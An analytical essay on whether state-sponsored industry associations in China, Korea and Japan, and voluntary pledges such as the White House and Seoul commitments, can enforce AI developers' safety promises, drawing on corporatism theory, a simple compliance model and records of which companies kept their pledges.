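# Can State-Sponsored Industry Associations Enforce AI Safety Commitments?

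## State-sponsored industry associations and what enforcement requires

A state-sponsored industry association is a body of competing firms that a government founds, licenses or directs, and uses to make or carry out policy. Governments have used such bodies to hold down wages, share out production, write technical standards and train apprentices. The main Chinese example in artificial intelligence is the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), founded in 2017. A government that wants AI developers to be careful can work through such a body or ask each company separately for a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law obliges the company to make. Either way, the government has to worry that companies will break their promises when keeping them becomes expensive.

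Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for dangerous abilities before release. A model is ready, the tests take four weeks, and a rival is about to launch something similar. Even well-meaning managers could be tempted to get around the promise. They could shorten the tests, run them on an earlier version of the model, or call the launch a "preview" and say that the promise covered only full releases.

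Customers could hold the developer to its word if they knew it had broken it and cared. The rival sees the launch date but not the test results, and it might also want to skip some of its own tests. Some employees know exactly what happened, but they work for the company. A ministry could act if it had both the legal power and engineers able to read the results, but many ministries lack one or the other. The case for an association is that it might fill this gap, because it is close enough to the firms to understand what they do and close enough to the state for them to take it seriously.

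### Corporatism and its two forms

Political scientists discuss these bodies as a form of corporatism, a term still associated with Mussolini and Salazar. Philippe Schmitter tried to make it a neutral description again. *Still the Century of Corporatism?* (Schmitter, 1974) defines a corporatist system as one in which a limited number of associations represent the interests of society, with one for each sector. Membership is compulsory, and the associations are hierarchical and do not compete with each other. The state recognises or licenses them, and sometimes creates them, and it grants each a monopoly on representing its sector. In return, the association accepts certain controls on whom it chooses as leaders and what it demands. The opposite of corporatism is pluralism, in which any number of groups form freely, compete for members and lobby without a state licence.

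Schmitter meant this as an ideal type. He wrote that no real country fully matches it, though Brazil and Portugal came rather close. Each feature helps enforcement in a different way. Compulsory membership stops a firm from escaping a penalty by resigning, and a monopoly leaves an expelled firm with no other association to join. Even an officially recognized AI association lacks both of these holds on its members if they can leave at will and join a competing one.

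The definition covers both Sweden and Portugal, which Schmitter admitted would make readers uncomfortable, so he divided corporatism into two forms. In societal corporatism, associations answer mainly to their members and extend their influence into the state; he called this form "autonomous and penetrative". In state corporatism, they answer mainly to the government, which extends its influence into them; he called this form "dependent and penetrated". The two forms differ in how their shared features came about. A societal association may hold its monopoly because it absorbed its competitors, and a state one because a ministry abolished them. Firms may have to join a societal association because it provides services they cannot do without, and a state one because a decree orders them to. Schmitter counted Sweden, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Norway and Denmark as societal cases, and the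 Portugal, Spain, Brazil and Mexico of his day as state ones. Because the two forms look much alike on paper, telling them apart requires finding out who picks the officers and who wins when the members and the ministry disagree.

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have moved from state corporatism to the societal form. *State corporatism and business associations in China* (Unger and Chan, 2015) describes how the state dominated business associations and unions while these were emerging economies, and how members gained influence with democratisation. China's associations have not made this move. Unger and Chan, who studied the country's two major business associations, expected state control to last for decades because the government is on guard against the same shift. An essay in American Affairs describes the Chinese system more favourably, crediting corporatist arrangements (some heavy-handed,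 some too decentralised) with keeping the support of the country's main economic interests. The two accounts are compatible, since firms can cooperate willingly with a body they do not control.

A Korean AI association and a Chinese one could have the same charter and still behave differently under pressure, because their officers would fear different people. An association's success in Korea or Japan under the older, state-led arrangement is weak evidence of what its successor could do today.

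### Authority on loan

*Private interest government* (Streeck and Schmitter, 1985) examines whether a state could hand some of its public responsibilities to the associations of particular sectors. It uses the term "private interest government" for an association that takes on such a task.

Streeck and Schmitter explain the mechanism most clearly in an essay from the same year, cited here in its Polish translation, *Wspólnota, rynek, państwo* (2015). In their account, the bargain typically begins when state agencies and an industry disagree over whether the state needs to intervene, and on what terms. If the state is strong enough and ready to take direct control, the firms acquire a new interest in keeping it out, and they will give up other things to do so. They offer to regulate themselves. The agency often accepts, even if it has to make real concessions, because it hopes for cheaper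 and more effective enforcement. The association then receives a share of the state's exclusive power to make binding decisions and enforce them.

The state can lend its authority indirectly. Streeck and Schmitter give the example of a standards body whose membership looks voluntary but whose norms the courts later use to settle liability cases. An AI developer that ignored such a body's testing standard would break no law at launch, but it might have to pay heavy damages after an accident.

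According to Streeck and Kenworthy's account of this literature in *Theories and Practices of Neocorporatism* (2005), both the state and the industry association gain from working together. The state gets expert information that it could not build up and maintain on its own, and firms usually trust their own representatives more than they trust officials. The association gains status and security, and its members avoid clumsy regulation. The expert information would matter a good deal in AI, where developers know more about their models than anybody else does.

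But the bargain depends on the government's threat to intervene directly. Streeck and Schmitter compare this threat to the sword of Damocles and argue that the negotiations could not happen without it. If the industry captures the agency, the threat disappears or stops working, and the association goes back to being a lobby with official privileges. Streeck and Kenworthy likewise say that the government needs capacity in reserve so that it can credibly threaten to step in. This is a problem for AI, because a government that delegates regulation for lack of engineers will also lack the engineers to take the job back.

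The association also has to satisfy both its members and the government. Streeck and Kenworthy describe a "logic of membership", which pulls it towards what its members want, and a "logic of influence", which pulls it towards the government. It offers the government disciplined members in exchange for privileges, and uses the privileges to keep the members in line. If it leans too far towards its members, it cannot deliver that discipline, and if it leans too far towards the government, it becomes an arm of the state and its members stop trusting it. Both things happened to European trade unions that agreed to restrain wages in the 1970s. Governments and employers offered tax relief, better pensions and other concessions in return, but the unions often failed to deliver because their members pressed for more. Other unions did cooperate, lost their members' confidence, and eventually had to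 withdraw. These were large, well-staffed organisations with decades of practice. An AI association that asked a member to sit out a four-week race would be asking for a comparable sacrifice with far fewer resources and far less experience.

*The Mirage of Neo-Corporatism* (1988) rejects private interest government altogether. It argues that such arrangements would violate basic principles of democratic legitimacy and control, and that no solid theory supports the hope that they would make the welfare state easier to govern. Evidence that they work could in principle answer the second objection, but the democratic objection would remain, because the people whom an unsafe model might harm have no vote in an association of AI developers.

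### From promise to penalty

Enforcement takes five steps: promise, measurement, detection, penalty and correction. The promise has to be specific enough to break. It could name the tests, the model version and the score above which the company will not release the model, whereas "We will test our models responsibly" fits almost any conduct. Measurement produces test results to compare with the promise. Detection means that somebody outside the company learns the results and notices the mismatch. A company can test a model well without sharing the results, and even an inspector with full access may have no test worth running. A penalty imposes a consequence for the breach. Correction means finishing the tests, repairing the model or withdrawing it, and is needed because a company could otherwise pay a fine and leave the untested model on the market.

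A little arithmetic shows how the steps fit together. Let $c$ be the cost of complying, $q$ the chance of detection, $S$ the penalty, and $b$ the benefit that depends on good standing, such as eligibility for government contracts. A firm that keeps its promise pays $c$ and enjoys $b$. A firm that breaks it saves $c$, forgoes $b$ and expects to lose $qS$ on average. So the firm complies when

$$c \le qS + b$$

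The condition assumes a firm that cares only about money, is indifferent to risk and knows all four numbers. The people who run real companies have moral concerns and miss things, so the condition is only a guide to incentives.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the four-week delay costs the developer $40 million and good standing is worth $10 million. The expected penalty then has to cover the remaining $30 million. That requires a penalty of $60 million if the chance of detection is one half, and $300 million if it is one in ten.

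The condition assumes that a firm that breaks its promise is certain to lose the benefit of good standing, $b$. That is right if the association grants the benefit only on proof, for instance as a certificate it issues after seeing the results. With ordinary membership, however, the firm loses $b$ only if it is caught, so the condition becomes $c \le q(S + b)$ and the penalty has to be larger.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the benefit requires proof (millions of dollars, invented) | Penalty needed if the firm keeps the benefit until caught |
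|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 70 |
| 25% | 120 | 150 |
| 10% | 300 | 390 |
| 5% | 600 | 790 |
| 1% | 3,000 | 3,990 |

Penalties have a ceiling in practice. If the largest penalty anyone would really impose on this developer is 100 million dollars, the chance of detection, $q$, has to reach 30 per cent to deter skimped work, even with a certificate. Detection requires both that an outsider examines the release and that the tests expose the skimped work. If outsiders examine one release in five and the available tests would expose skimped work half the time, $q$ is one in ten.

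An association might also lower the necessary penalty by getting rivals to agree to test, which separate promises cannot do. When a rival is free to launch, a developer that stops to test falls four weeks behind. When every member has agreed to test, the developer gives up only the chance to get ahead. Suppose that chance is worth 25 million dollars. The cost of complying then drops from 40 million to 25 million, and at one-in-ten detection (with a certificate) the necessary penalty drops from 300 million to 150 million. In a market where the first mover takes nearly everything, the chance to get ahead could be worth more than the loss from falling behind, and the agreement would then need heavier penalties to hold. The agreement also doesn't help if the rival is outside the association.

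One can judge any arrangement for holding developers to their promises by four tests. Compliance means that firms behave differently from how they would have behaved anyway, so keeping a promise to do what a company already planned is not evidence of it. Information sharing means that firms pass on what they know about dangers and failures, including their own. Credible sanctioning requires a penalty that the firm expects to face and that outweighs what it gains from the breach. Resistance to capture requires that the rule-maker keep restraining the firms rather than come to serve them. The tests can conflict, because heavy penalties give a firm a reason to hide its failures, and the closeness that makes firms willing to talk also makes capture easy.

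### Price pacts and safety pacts

Much of the evidence from East Asia concerns prices and output, so it can be applied to AI safety only with care. The Sumitomo Metals dispute in Japan in the 1960s, for example, was about how much steel a mill could produce.

Members of a price pact lose sales when one firm breaks it, so they have every reason to look for the cheat and complain. When an AI developer skips a safety test, however, the harm falls mostly on outsiders. The other members lose at most a little ground in the market, though one bad accident can bring distrust and legislation down on all of them. Harm to outsiders enters the compliance condition only if a court or government builds it into the penalty. Streeck and Schmitter regarded making self-governing groups bear as much as possible of the burden they place on others as a main problem of public control. One remedy they discuss is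 a broad organisation that includes the conflicting interests. This can work for wages because, as Streeck and Kenworthy explain, when a bargain covers most of the workforce, the union's own members suffer the higher prices and lost jobs that an excessive raise causes. But an association of AI developers does not include the public, however many developers join.

A breach of a safety commitment is also harder to detect than a breach of a price agreement. A price is on the invoice, and a customer who gets a secret discount from one mill will mention it to the next. Outsiders can't easily tell skimped testing from thorough testing, because the model is released either way and, if the danger is rare, usually nothing goes wrong.

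Retaliation is also a poor way to enforce a safety pact. Members of a cartel can punish a price-cutter by cutting their own prices, which hurts him and benefits customers. The equivalent in a safety pact would be to skip one's own tests, which would make the problem worse, so the penalty has to come from somewhere other than ordinary competition. Violations can also be harder to reverse. A mill that exceeds its quota this quarter can produce less in the next, but a developer that has published an untested model for anyone to download cannot get the copies back.

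## Government-organised AI associations in China, Korea and Japan

Four Chinese government bodies led the founding of the AIIA in October 2017: the economic planning commission, the science ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet (Luong and Arnold, 2021, *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*). They wanted it to help carry out the national AI plan, which the cabinet had published a few months earlier. The AIIA's task was to get companies, universities and local governments to work together on developing AI, and the safety pledges came later.

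### How the AIIA works

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, runs the AIIA's secretariat. In July 2025, Yu Xiaohui was both president of CAICT and secretary-general of the AIIA. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the alliance as part of CAICT, while Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* treats it as an industry body that works closely with CAICT. Either way, the official who would have to accuse a member of breaking a commitment also runs a ministry institute, and he probably worries more about the ministry than about the members.

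Most of the AIIA's members are companies, but the state's share is larger in the senior tiers. Luong and Arnold found 567 names on the membership list of March 2020, although the alliance reported 630 members. Of the 567, 511 were companies, 31 were academic institutions and 21 were government entities. Across the three membership tiers, state-owned enterprises and government bodies made up 9 per cent of the ordinary members, 19 per cent of the board members and nearly half of the vice-chairs. The vice-chairs included large private firms (Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei) as well as China Mobile and two state-owned defence and electronics groups. These figures are more than six years old and predate DeepSeek.

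The alliance had ten working groups in 2021, on subjects such as standards, regulation and intellectual property. They gathered views from members and officials and published white papers. The alliance also held conferences, trained engineers and ran competitions. Luong and Arnold thought it reasonable to assume that the state's interests would usually prevail when they diverged from the firms'. They cited the alliance's position on standards for AI chips, where it wanted authoritative third parties, including itself, to take the lead over private companies.

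All this puts the AIIA close to Schmitter's state corporatism, but it lacks two important features of that model, compulsory membership and a monopoly. A state-affiliated research centre counted 190 industry alliances in Chinese AI in 2019, twice as many as in 2017. Many were local bodies with little to offer a national developer, but a firm that fell out with the AIIA would have had other alliances to join.

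The AIIA cannot impose administrative fines on its members. Chinese law reserves that power for state agencies and organisations that a law or regulation specifically authorises, and no law authorises the AIIA. An alliance can in principle write contractual penalties or expulsion into its own rules, but none of the AIIA's safety pledges makes a breach grounds for either.

Expulsion might still hurt if membership were worth a lot. iDeepWise, which won the AIIA's medical AI competition in 2018, received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and 20 million yuan of investment from a state-backed fund. The total, about 4 million dollars, could decide whether a startup survives but would matter little to Alibaba. Some cities go further. Hangzhou requires companies to take part in its local technology alliance before they can apply for certain research subsidies.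 These are examples of $b$, the benefit of good standing in the compliance condition. But Hangzhou only requires participation, and a firm can participate without testing its models properly.

### Two bodies that are easy to confuse with it

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a group of institutions rather than an association of firms, despite its similar English name. Its Chinese name uses the word for "network". Eight institutions launched it in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit: three universities and academies, three state-backed laboratories, and two MIIT think tanks, including CAICT. None is a commercial developer, though the Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own models.

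China presents CnAISDA as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, concludes that its main function was to represent China in international discussions. Unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA did not seem set up to test models itself, although several of its members do. It imposed no requirements on Chinese developers. According to an AI Frontiers article based largely on the same research, it had no staff or budget of its own in 2025. An official of the economic planning commission has publicly confirmed that the government backs it.

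The Internet Society of China is much older. It has represented the whole internet industry since 2001, and AI is only one of its subjects. It too has strong links to MIIT. One of its vice-chairs, Zhao Zhiguo, used to be the ministry's chief engineer (王 and 张, 2026). So a Chinese developer that deals with the alliance, the network and the society may meet people from the same ministry in all three.

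### The draft pledge of 2019

The AIIA published a draft of its first set of promises on 31 May 2019 and gave its members and the public a month to comment. The English text in New America's *Translation* (2019) has 18 articles, most of which state values, such as that AI should respect human dignity, treat people fairly and avoid harm. The most concrete safety promise is to ensure that humans can supervise a system and quickly take control of it.

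Two articles deal with enforcement. In one, signatories promise to "progressively build and strengthen industry supervision mechanisms", so the drafters evidently thought such mechanisms did not yet exist. In the other, they promise to make principles such as controllability and transparency easier to measure, and to build the capacity to assess them. The draft has no penalties. Signatories accept "society's supervision", and the AIIA keeps the right to revise and interpret the pledge.

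The right to interpret could matter, even though it sounds like boilerplate. Under the 2019 draft, the AIIA would have decided whether a "preview" like the one in the earlier example counts as a release.

### What 17 companies promised in December 2024

The alliance's next pledge, released on 24 December 2024, was a shorter list of six commitments that named the "first companies" to sign. The English copy of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) translates some of the names literally, so DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and 01.AI as "Zero One Everything". The other signatories were Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, Zhipu, MiniMax, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, 360, China Mobile and the AI arm of China Telecom.

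The 17 signatories included most of the leading Chinese developers of the time, though not Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, called the commitments the strongest collective position Chinese industry had yet taken. The alliance had several hundred members, so signing was evidently not a condition of membership.

A second text followed in July 2025, CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (*China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*, 2025). It repeats the first five commitments almost word for word, rewrites the sixth and adds a seventh.

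| Subject of the commitment | What someone with access could check | What the company decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team and risk management | Whether one person is in charge, a team exists, and written procedures cover development and use | Where to set its "risk baseline", and what counts as an appropriate safeguard for an open model |
| Model testing | Whether experts attacked the model to find its faults before each release or update | Which tests to run, for how long, and what result should stop a release |
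| Data security | Whether it encrypts operational data, limits access, and looks for harmful examples planted in its training data | How accurate and reliable the training data has to be |
| Infrastructure security | Whether it has hired or assigned people to try to break in, and has an emergency plan with named responsibilities | How often to do this, and to whom to report the weaknesses |
| Transparency | Whether the model's documentation describes its abilities, limits and risks | How much detail to give, and whether to publish any test results |
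| Frontier safety research | Whether it has published research | How much to do, and on which risks |
| International cooperation and public education (2025 only) | Whether its staff attend dialogues and run courses | Nearly everything |

The transparency commitment is the easiest to check, because anyone can read the documentation of a public model. Data security is the next easiest, because an auditor can establish whether a database is encrypted, and a leak of users' files would be public evidence of failure. The promise to appoint a safety team is also easy to verify, but keeping it is little evidence of safety, because a company can ignore the team.

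Testing is the most important commitment for dangerous models, and it has the largest gap. The commitment covers every release and update, so the developer with the four-week tests would break it by testing an earlier version and releasing the new one untested. But the developer would still comply if it tested the right version for only three days, or if it released the model despite bad results. The 2024 text, unlike the 2019 draft, also does not make anyone responsible for deciding whether a preview is a release.

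The commitment is also vague about what the tests are for. For large models, it prioritises general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, as well as performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Tests in these areas mostly show whether the product works. A model could do well on all of them and still help someone make a pathogen, and no clause in the 2024 text requires a test for that.

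AI Frontiers reported that the commitments closely mirror those that developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul seven months earlier. Concordia AI also saw similarities but noted that the Seoul signatories put more emphasis on defining critical risk thresholds, levels of danger that call for action. Concordia AI's reading is better on enforcement, because a threshold turns a promise to test a model into a promise not to release it under certain conditions, and neither the 2024 nor the 2025 text has any thresholds. The "risk baseline" in the first commitment might have served as one if the companies had agreed on a common baseline, or at least promised to publish their own. Instead, each company sets a baseline that suits its "actual needs" (a literal translation of the Chinese) and is free to change it.

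The July 2025 revision made the research commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another. In 2024 the companies undertook to assess risks in new applications, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. In the 2025 version, they instead promise to study how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent such abuse in high-risk situations. Preventing abuse is more ambitious than assessing a risk, and it brings the text closer to concerns about weapons and cyberattacks. But the new version omits agents, robots and uncontrollable elements, and does not name the risk that a system might escape its operators' control, which the 2024 version only touched on. The seventh commitment, on international cooperation and public education, has little to do with how any company builds a model.

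Neither version has a penalty clause. The companies agree to "the oversight of all stakeholders", but this gives no particular stakeholder the right to see anything. Concordia AI noted the lack of binding enforcement but was somewhat encouraged by CAICT's follow-up request that signatories report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and the datasets they used for testing. A company might well answer because CAICT is an institute of the ministry, but CAICT had that influence before the pledge, and the pledge only gives it an occasion to use it.

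### Did DeepSeek refuse to sign again?

An article in AI Frontiers presented the July 2025 framework as a second round of the December commitments and reported that DeepSeek, among others, was "conspicuously absent" from it. DeepSeek was by then the most famous AI company in China, so its refusal would have seriously weakened the arrangement. A reader called the article highly misleading, saying that the framework was the AIIA's plan for future work and that no company had been asked to sign it yet. The reader added that DeepSeek had just described publicly how it was carrying out its December commitments.

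The documents support neither side fully. DeepSeek's name is on the December 2024 list, and there is no sign that it withdrew. The July 2025 framework has no list of signatories, so no company can be missing from one. According to its preamble, the members of CnAISDA are launching the framework. These members are universities, laboratories and think tanks. Yu Xiaohui presented it in Shanghai with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and MIIT's other think tank.

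But the reader's description of the framework as a work plan does not fit the text either, because it has no tasks or dates. The framework consists of seven promises in the same form as the original six and is described in its own text as a "code of conduct". In its announcement, CAICT promises to put the framework into practice with the "signing companies" but doesn't name them. They could be the 17 companies of December 2024 or a new group.

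The claim that DeepSeek turned down a second pledge is therefore unproven, and proving it would take a dated list of July signatories. A more basic problem with the framework is that a company accused of breaking the two new parts of the 2025 text could fairly answer that it never agreed to them. The universities that launched the framework can't act for the companies in keeping a promise to test commercial models.

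### The agent pacts of 2026

Chinese pledges in 2026 turned to AI agents. According to Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026), the cyberspace, planning and industry regulators jointly issued guidelines that May on agents' security, technical standards and adoption by industry. The guidelines define agents, in Sinocism's translation, as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act on their own. They also call for stronger self-discipline in the industry, and several associations were soon working on it.

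In July the Internet Society of China presented a pact on how AI agents collect, process and use personal information. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports that the 31 first signatories include Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Volcano Engine. 凤凰网科技's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (2026) reports that CAICT's chief engineer, Wei Ran, explained the pact at the launch and told companies they needed to control risks at every stage, from collecting data to storing and processing it. In August the Payment and Clearing Association of China issued a separate pact on agents that make payments (李, 2026, *中国支付清算协会发布《智能体支付应用自律公约》*).

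On 4 November 2026, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, the government institute CAICT and 19 other organisations published the broadest of the pacts, a self-discipline convention on the development of AI agents. CAICT helped write it, and another official body, the China Federation of Internet Societies, organised the drafting. The business site 财经网's *中国信通院、腾讯、蚂蚁、阿里、抖音等共同起草发布智能体发展自律公约* (2026) describes the convention as a concrete step to carry out the self-discipline task that the government set in its May guidelines.

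The founders include Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, Douyin, Huawei and Tencent, as well as the phone makers Xiaomi, OPPO and Honor and the security firms QiAnXin, Sangfor and 360. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) lists nearly all of the 20. DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax, all signatories in 2024, are not among those listed. This may mean little, since the convention is largely about connecting agents to phones, apps and payment systems, where these three companies matter less.

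Four of the convention's eight measures have little to do with restraint. Two are about connecting agents to each other, one is about getting industry to use them faster, and one is about making the technology widely available. The other four concern trust, security, governance and users' rights. The security measure, which 崔 (2026) quotes at length in *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约*, is the most specific commitment in any of these pledges to keeping a system under control. The founders undertake to develop risk assessment, monitoring of running agents, limits on their behaviour, and a circuit-breaker that stops an agent when something goes wrong. They also promise to set up a joint system for sharing risk information. The stated aim is to prevent agents from exceeding their authority, leaking private data or getting out of control.

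A circuit-breaker is a promising subject for a commitment because an inspector can test whether it stops the agent. The convention would need to specify how fast it must work and in what conditions, but the founders left that open. They also undertake only to "strive" for reliability in models and plug-ins. 第一财经's *华为、阿里等20家单位：共同抵制利用智能体实施算法压榨、黑灰产等行为* (2026) quotes a governance promise to develop tests of whether agents comply with laws and public morals. The AIIA's draft made a similar promise to develop the means of measurement seven years earlier.

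The founders also said they would accept supervision by industry organisations and the public. DoNews' *智能体自律公约发布，跨系统协作重视信任与安全* (2026) notes that the convention is not binding and that its effect will depend on whether companies build its rules into their products.

A public register of AI agents could change this, though for now that is speculation. Ao Li, a vice-president of CAICT, told 崔 that agents from different companies will need an organisation with public credibility to manage their identities, and a public register through which they can find each other. He was talking about cutting the cost of connection, and the technology is still at the trial stage. But an association that ran such a register could require proof that an agent had passed a safety test before listing it, and an agent that others cannot find or recognise would lose much of its commercial value.

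The pacts also show that China is far from having the single association per sector in Schmitter's definition. Between July and November 2026, three bodies issued pledges about agents, and Alibaba and Tencent joined at least two of them. This overlap could help if each association monitored its own area closely, but it could also let a company cite whichever pledge suits it best.

### Korea: an association in the statute book

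Korea, by contrast, provides for an industry association in law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, allows people who work in AI to establish a Korea AI Promotion Association with the science minister's approval. The association is a legal person, and the state may help fund it. Its tasks are to encourage the use of AI, collect statistics, run shared facilities, train specialists, help firms expand abroad and teach people about safe and trustworthy AI. The government can also delegate work to it.

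The association's role is promotion, as its name suggests. The Act does not oblige any developer to join, or authorise the association to write binding safety rules, inspect members or fine them. The association's articles determine who may be a member, and general civil law governs the rest. The association could presumably expel a firm under those articles, but the firm would keep its right to develop and sell AI.

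Companies, universities and research institutes may also choose to set up their own ethics committees under the Act. The committee can check whether the organisation follows the government's ethical principles, look into risks to safety and human rights, and train staff. The organisation chooses the members, but they can't all be of the same sex. At least one must have the knowledge to judge social and ethical questions, and at least one must come from outside the organisation, though the rest may all be employees. The Act does not require the committee to publish its findings or to report to the ministry or the association.

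Korea's more promising tool is certification. The Act directs the ministry to support organisations that verify and certify the safety of AI on their own initiative. Developers of "high-impact" AI (systems used in areas such as healthcare, energy and hiring) should try to obtain a certificate in advance, and public agencies must give priority to certified systems when choosing high-impact AI. This is close to the benefit on proof in the compliance condition, because a firm that can't show a certificate is at a disadvantage in public procurement. How much certification restrains developers will depend on how strict the certifiers are, and certifiers who compete for customers may have reason to be lenient. Certification also puts less pressure on developers of general-purpose models, who mostly sell to private customers.

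Companies answer directly to the ministry for the duties the Act does impose, and the association has no role. For instance, developers have to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and the ministry can fine a company that fails to do so up to 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars).

### Japan: guidelines without an association

Japan's AI law, which parliament passed in May 2025 and which took full effect that September, creates no industry association. It sets up a headquarters in the cabinet under the prime minister and instructs the government to draw up a national AI plan and guidelines in line with international norms. Companies that develop or use AI have a duty to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and interests and then give the companies guidance and advice, but the law has no penalties for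 companies that fail to cooperate or ignore the advice.

Japanese firms have formed their own associations. The Japan Deep Learning Association, founded in 2017, certifies engineers and publishes model rules that companies can adopt for their staff's use of generative AI. It can deny certification to engineers who fail its exam, but the AI law gives it no authority over developers and no exclusive right to represent them.

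Japan's AI law closely resembles what Japanese officials call administrative guidance, in which a ministry makes informal, non-binding requests of firms. Such requests have sometimes worked very well in Japan, largely because the ministry also controlled things the firms needed, such as import licences. The AI law lets the government make requests but gives it no similar leverage. A developer that ignored the government's advice might find officials less helpful in other matters, and might suffer if they published the results of an investigation. It is hard to say how much either would hurt a large foreign developer that trains its models abroad and needs little from the Japanese government.

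## Voluntary AI commitments without an association

The American, British and French governments have mostly approached AI developers directly. Officials and companies agree on a list of promises, an executive signs for each company, and the government publishes the companies' names. Four such lists cover most of the leading developers outside China and a few inside it.

| List | Who signed | Main promises | Deadline | Who checks |
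|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023–24 | 16 companies, mostly American | Eight promises, including testing for dangerous abilities, guarding models against theft and labelling AI-made content | None | Nobody appointed |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, 20 by February 2025, three of them Chinese | Publish a safety framework that defines intolerable risks, and hold back any model that exceeds them | February 2025, for the framework | Nobody appointed |
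| White House accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | Four layers of internal controls and audits | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An auditor that each company hires, and a committee of its own board |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine or ten companies (the published lists differ) | Disclose known risks, build shutdown mechanisms, share news of serious incidents | None | National authorities, and outside evaluators "where appropriate" |

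Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four. Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the accord, while Google and Meta did the opposite. The advantage of these lists over wholly separate promises is that rivals sign the same text, so a developer that stops to test can hope that its competitors are testing too, though it has no right to inspect their laboratories to check.

### Scoring the White House commitments

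The Biden administration obtained voluntary AI commitments from companies in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The first text covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it did not cover a company's next model if that model was still behind the industry leader's. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they would start immediately and continue until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

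The White House set up no system to monitor the commitments, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They did the monitoring themselves, using the wording of the commitments to break the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For instance, they turned the promise to do research on risks to society into four questions, one of which was whether the company takes steps to protect children. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores. A company earned a point only if a document it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Press reports, leaks and outside analyses did not count, so a company could earn a point for its own account even if a journalist had contradicted it.

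The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. On six of the eight promises, at least one company earned full marks. Companies did worst by far on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it. The average for that promise was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Its three indicators covered cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The average implies about eight points out of a possible 48, all earned by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

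A zero means the researchers found no adequate public document. It does not prove that the company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments (on reporting models' abilities, limits and risks) was a promise to publish. A company may guard its weights well and say little about it, since describing the defences would help a thief. Wang and colleagues also note that some signatories largely do not develop models, and so have few weights to guard. Apple had been a signatory for only five months when the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The 17 per cent is therefore good evidence that the public could not tell whether the weights were protected, though only weak evidence that they were unprotected.

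High scores have a similar weakness, because a company that does something it promised may have been doing it already. OpenAI, for example, had brought in outside experts to attack GPT-4 before it signed the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether they changed their conduct. Without such a report, the scores are weak evidence that the promises had any effect.

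The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety information, and each scored at least 60 per cent. The forum might have made its members more careful, but these figures can't separate its effect from other possible causes. All six companies signed in the first round, in which the only other signatory was Inflection, and they are large or very well-funded developers that publish a lot about their models. Two of the 30 indicators also cover a forum or mechanism for sharing information, so membership may have earned a few points directly.

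### The Seoul promise and who kept it

The British and Korean governments asked companies for more definite commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government announced on 21 May 2024 that 16 companies had agreed, including Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, the signatories agreed to assess the risks of their models at every stage, set thresholds for unacceptable risk and explain how they would stay below them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below the threshold. MLex (2025) reported that the companies were expected to present their frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

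Outsiders can hold a company to a threshold, although the Seoul text lets each company choose its own. The duty to publish a framework was even easier to check, because it had a deadline and anyone can see whether a framework is online. The non-profit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks these frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 12 companies had published one. According to the late-2025 version of METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Six other signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

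About 60 per cent of the signatories did what they had promised, some at the last moment. Meta, for example, published its framework a week before the Paris summit. The six that published nothing were by then most of a year late, and the governments that had collected the promises had no agreed way to respond. The update notes on the page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) list new signatories but not which signatories published a framework.

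### American and Chinese developers on the same promises

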